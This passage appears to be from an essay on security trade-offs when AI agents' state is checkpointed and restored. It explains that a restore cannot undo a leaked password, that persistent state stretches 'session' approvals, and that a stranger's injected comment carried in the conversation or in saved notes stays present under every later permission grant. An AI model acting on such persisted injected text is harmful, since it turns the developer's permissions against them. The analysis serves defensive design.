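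People may also take more risks when they can undo the results. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Sprites suggests taking a checkpoint before an unattended experiment and restoring it if something goes wrong. This is sensible advice for a broken installation, but a restore can't undo a password leak, so the advice could mislead a developer who relies on it when giving an agent network access.

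As a side effect, starting afresh also empties the agent's context and its programs' memory, closes old connections and ends any approval that lasts only for the session. A system that carries everything across a restart loses this cleanup. An approval "for this session" that would last an hour in a one-hour session lasts three days in a run like the one Bhardwaj mentioned. Injected text in saved notes or memory also survives the restart.

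Faster changes let a developer grant each permission for less time, but saving the agent's state keeps passwords and untrusted text available for longer. Suppose the developer uses 2-second restores to limit each permission to ten minutes, but carries the same conversation through all twelve of the day's changes. A stranger's comment from the first hour then remains in the conversation under every set of permissions the agent receives later that day, and an attacker needs only one of those sets to be useful. If the developer had used 90-second restarts with an empty context each time, and no notes repeated the comment, it would have been present only under the permissions in force when the agent read it.
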